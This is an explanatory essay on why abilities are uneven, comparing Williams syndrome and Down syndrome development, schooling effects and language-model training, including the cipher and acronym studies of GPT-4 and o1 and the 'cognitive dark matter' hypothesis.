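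If people with Williams syndrome were born with the uneven abilities seen in adults, babies with the syndrome should already be relatively good with words and bad with numbers. *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders* (Paterson et al., 1999) found that babies' profiles did not match those of adults. *Language and number in Down syndrome* (Paterson, 2001) describes the vocabulary test. Very young children, mostly aged two to three, saw pairs of photographs while a researcher told them to look at one, such as the cat or the shoes. Children with Williams syndrome and children with Down syndrome both looked longer at the right picture, but did only about as well as typical children half their age. Among adults, those with Williams syndrome had clearly better vocabularies than those with Down syndrome.

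To test whether the children noticed changes in number, the researchers showed them pictures of two objects until they lost interest, then showed two new objects beside three new objects. The children with Williams syndrome looked longer at the three, so they had apparently noticed the change. The children with Down syndrome showed no sign of noticing it. Among adults, however, people with Down syndrome do better with numbers than people with Williams syndrome.

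The study compared different people at different ages, but researchers would have to follow the same children for years to see a profile change. It also included only about a dozen young children with Williams syndrome, and noticing that three isn't two is much simpler than adult arithmetic. Still, the results are good evidence against assuming that an adult's strengths and weaknesses were there from the start.

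People, like AI systems, can also get normal scores through an unusual process. Adults with Williams syndrome score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition. Yet *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy* reports that babies with the syndrome noticed when the eyes in a drawing of a face changed shape but not when the same features were rearranged. Typical babies noticed the rearrangement.

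Karmiloff-Smith explains uneven profiles of ability by small early differences that grow. One of her examples is a simulation in which a simple neural network received the same images through two channels. Activity changed quickly in one channel and slowly in the other. After training, the fast channel represented where objects were and the slow one represented what they were, though nobody had built in either specialization.

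Her other example is a family in Costa Rica with an inherited form of deafness. The faulty gene slightly weakens a protein that helps cells keep their shape. Cells in most of the body still work well, but the hair cells of the ear need to be very stiff, so the only symptom is deafness. A small general fault can look like the failure of one specialized ability.

### Schooling

Schooling also shapes people's ability profiles. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, so the effect isn't just due to brighter children staying longer.

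If some people get more or better schooling than others, and schooling improves many abilities, those abilities will correlate even if they don't help each other. A compulsory curriculum also limits the gaps between a child's abilities. A child who loves reading but hates maths still has to study maths for several hours a week, and a teacher will usually notice if they fall far behind.

### Predicting the next word

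A language model begins as a neural network that knows nothing. Developers give it the start of a text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. They then adjust the network to make the actual next word slightly more likely, and repeat this across an enormous amount of text. As a simplification, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = \sum_k f_k L_k$$

where f is the share of the text that calls for skill k and L is the model's error when it needs that skill. A given improvement in a skill that matters for one word in a hundred reduces the total 10,000 times as much as the same improvement in a skill that matters for one word in a million. Rare skills can still improve if they share something with common ones, but training puts little direct pressure on them.

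Thomas McCoy and his colleagues predicted from this that models would do better when the right answer is a common kind of text, even when the task doesn't depend on how common the text is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they tested GPT-4 on messages in a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding rule was the same for every message, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

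A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's decoding favours the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong answer is 100 times more common in text. Combining the two gives odds of

$$20 \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5}$$

so the model is five times as likely to give the wrong answer.

People are also better with familiar material. Chase and Simon's chess master could rebuild positions from real games but not random ones, and proofreaders miss mistakes because they see the word they expect. But a person decoding a message one letter at a time would probably finish even if the words were strange.

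### Learning from checkable answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model has no success to learn from. The method therefore works best on problems that a program can check and that the model can already solve occasionally, including many in mathematics and programming.

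This training can also improve weaker abilities. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had trained this way to reason step by step (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, 2024). Earlier models did much better on common versions of some tasks than on rare ones, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On the acronym task, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

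But o1 still showed the older pattern. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote many more reasoning steps for rare acronyms than for common ones, even though it got both right.

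McCoy and colleagues tested a model released in September 2024, so current models may do much better. The researchers suggested letting models run programs, and a short program decodes likely and unlikely messages equally well. That would fix the decoding errors without changing the model's tendency to prefer common text in other tasks.

### Cognitive dark matter

Text records what people said, but rarely how they thought of it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that this is the main reason AI's abilities are uneven. They use "cognitive dark matter" for mental processes that affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their examples include monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy when something isn't working, learning throughout life, coming up with new explanations, common sense, and understanding emotions.

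For their main example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endings in which White can win in one move. None of the models could do it reliably in ten attempts each. They could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but they often included impossible positions, such as one in which Black was already in check on White's turn. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked that the endings worked. Mineault and colleagues admit that newer models may already have solved this problem.

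They also looked at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, divided by the length it completes 50% of the time, is

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete half of tasks that take about three hours. For models since GPT-4, the ratio of the first task length to the second is about 0.2, so the second length is five hours. For people the ratio is about 0.04, which makes it 25 hours. Mineault and colleagues think the human ratio is lower because people notice and correct their mistakes. Newer models can do far longer tasks than GPT-4 could, but their ratio has hardly changed, which suggests that they make fewer mistakes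 but are not much better at recovering from them. The human ratio is rough because it is based on only two points on a curve.

This hypothesis helps explain why models fail within subjects where they usually do well. If many tasks rely on the same process for checking one's work, a weakness in that process could cause wrong answers in any subject. The hypothesis may also explain the advice to walk to the repair shop. Because everyone knows that a car has to be at the shop to be repaired, people rarely write it down.

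The evidence that missing data causes these weaknesses is less convincing. Mineault and colleagues point out that most large brain-recording projects have studied vision and language, which AI does well, and few have studied the abilities that AI lacks. But AI companies did not need brain recordings to build systems that are good at vision and language. Children can't see other people's thoughts either, and learn common sense from what people do and say. They do have brains similar to those people's and act in the world themselves, so AI's different design or its lack of such experience might explain its weaknesses just as well as missing data.

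To help settle this, Mineault and colleagues propose collecting eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings from people doing such tasks, starting with about 500 hours, and training models on them. If those models became better at checking their work than models given the same amount of extra ordinary training, the hypothesis would have much stronger support.

### The three processes compared

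| | Evolution | Development | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | Survival and reproduction | What a child needs, enjoys or has to learn | Prediction of text, then success on chosen tasks and approval from users |
| Source of information | Many generations of lives | One person's experience and lessons | Huge amounts of text and images, then practice problems |
| What abilities share | Genes, a body and a supply of energy | A brain, limited time and help from other abilities | One network |
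| Cost of failure | Fewer descendants | Missed goals, injury or embarrassment | A slightly worse average, or nothing if nobody tests the skill |
| How gaps close | Selection over generations | Practice, teaching and other ways of doing the task | New data, rewards or tools, usually after developers notice |

### Which likenesses survive

In all three processes, abilities become strongest where improvement brings a benefit. Nutcrackers remember places because their ancestors lived on buried seeds, SF remembered digits because he practised, and models are good at programming partly because developers reward programs that work.

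People and models tend to have different gaps. People have trouble with recently invented tasks, such as reading and long division, and with tasks that exceed the brain's limits, such as remembering 50 digits. Models tend to have trouble with things that text seldom or never mentions, or that training doesn't reward. A list of common human weaknesses would therefore be a poor guide to where a chatbot will fail, and its training data and rewards would be a better one.

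People with exceptional abilities also have ordinary competence, because they use it every day and suffer when it fails. Training has no equivalent pressure, so a model can be excellent at mathematics but unreliable at simpler tasks. This difference comes from how companies train models now. Developers could test a model on thousands of everyday tasks and judge it by its worst results instead of its average, which would bring training closer to the conditions that gave animals their broad competence.
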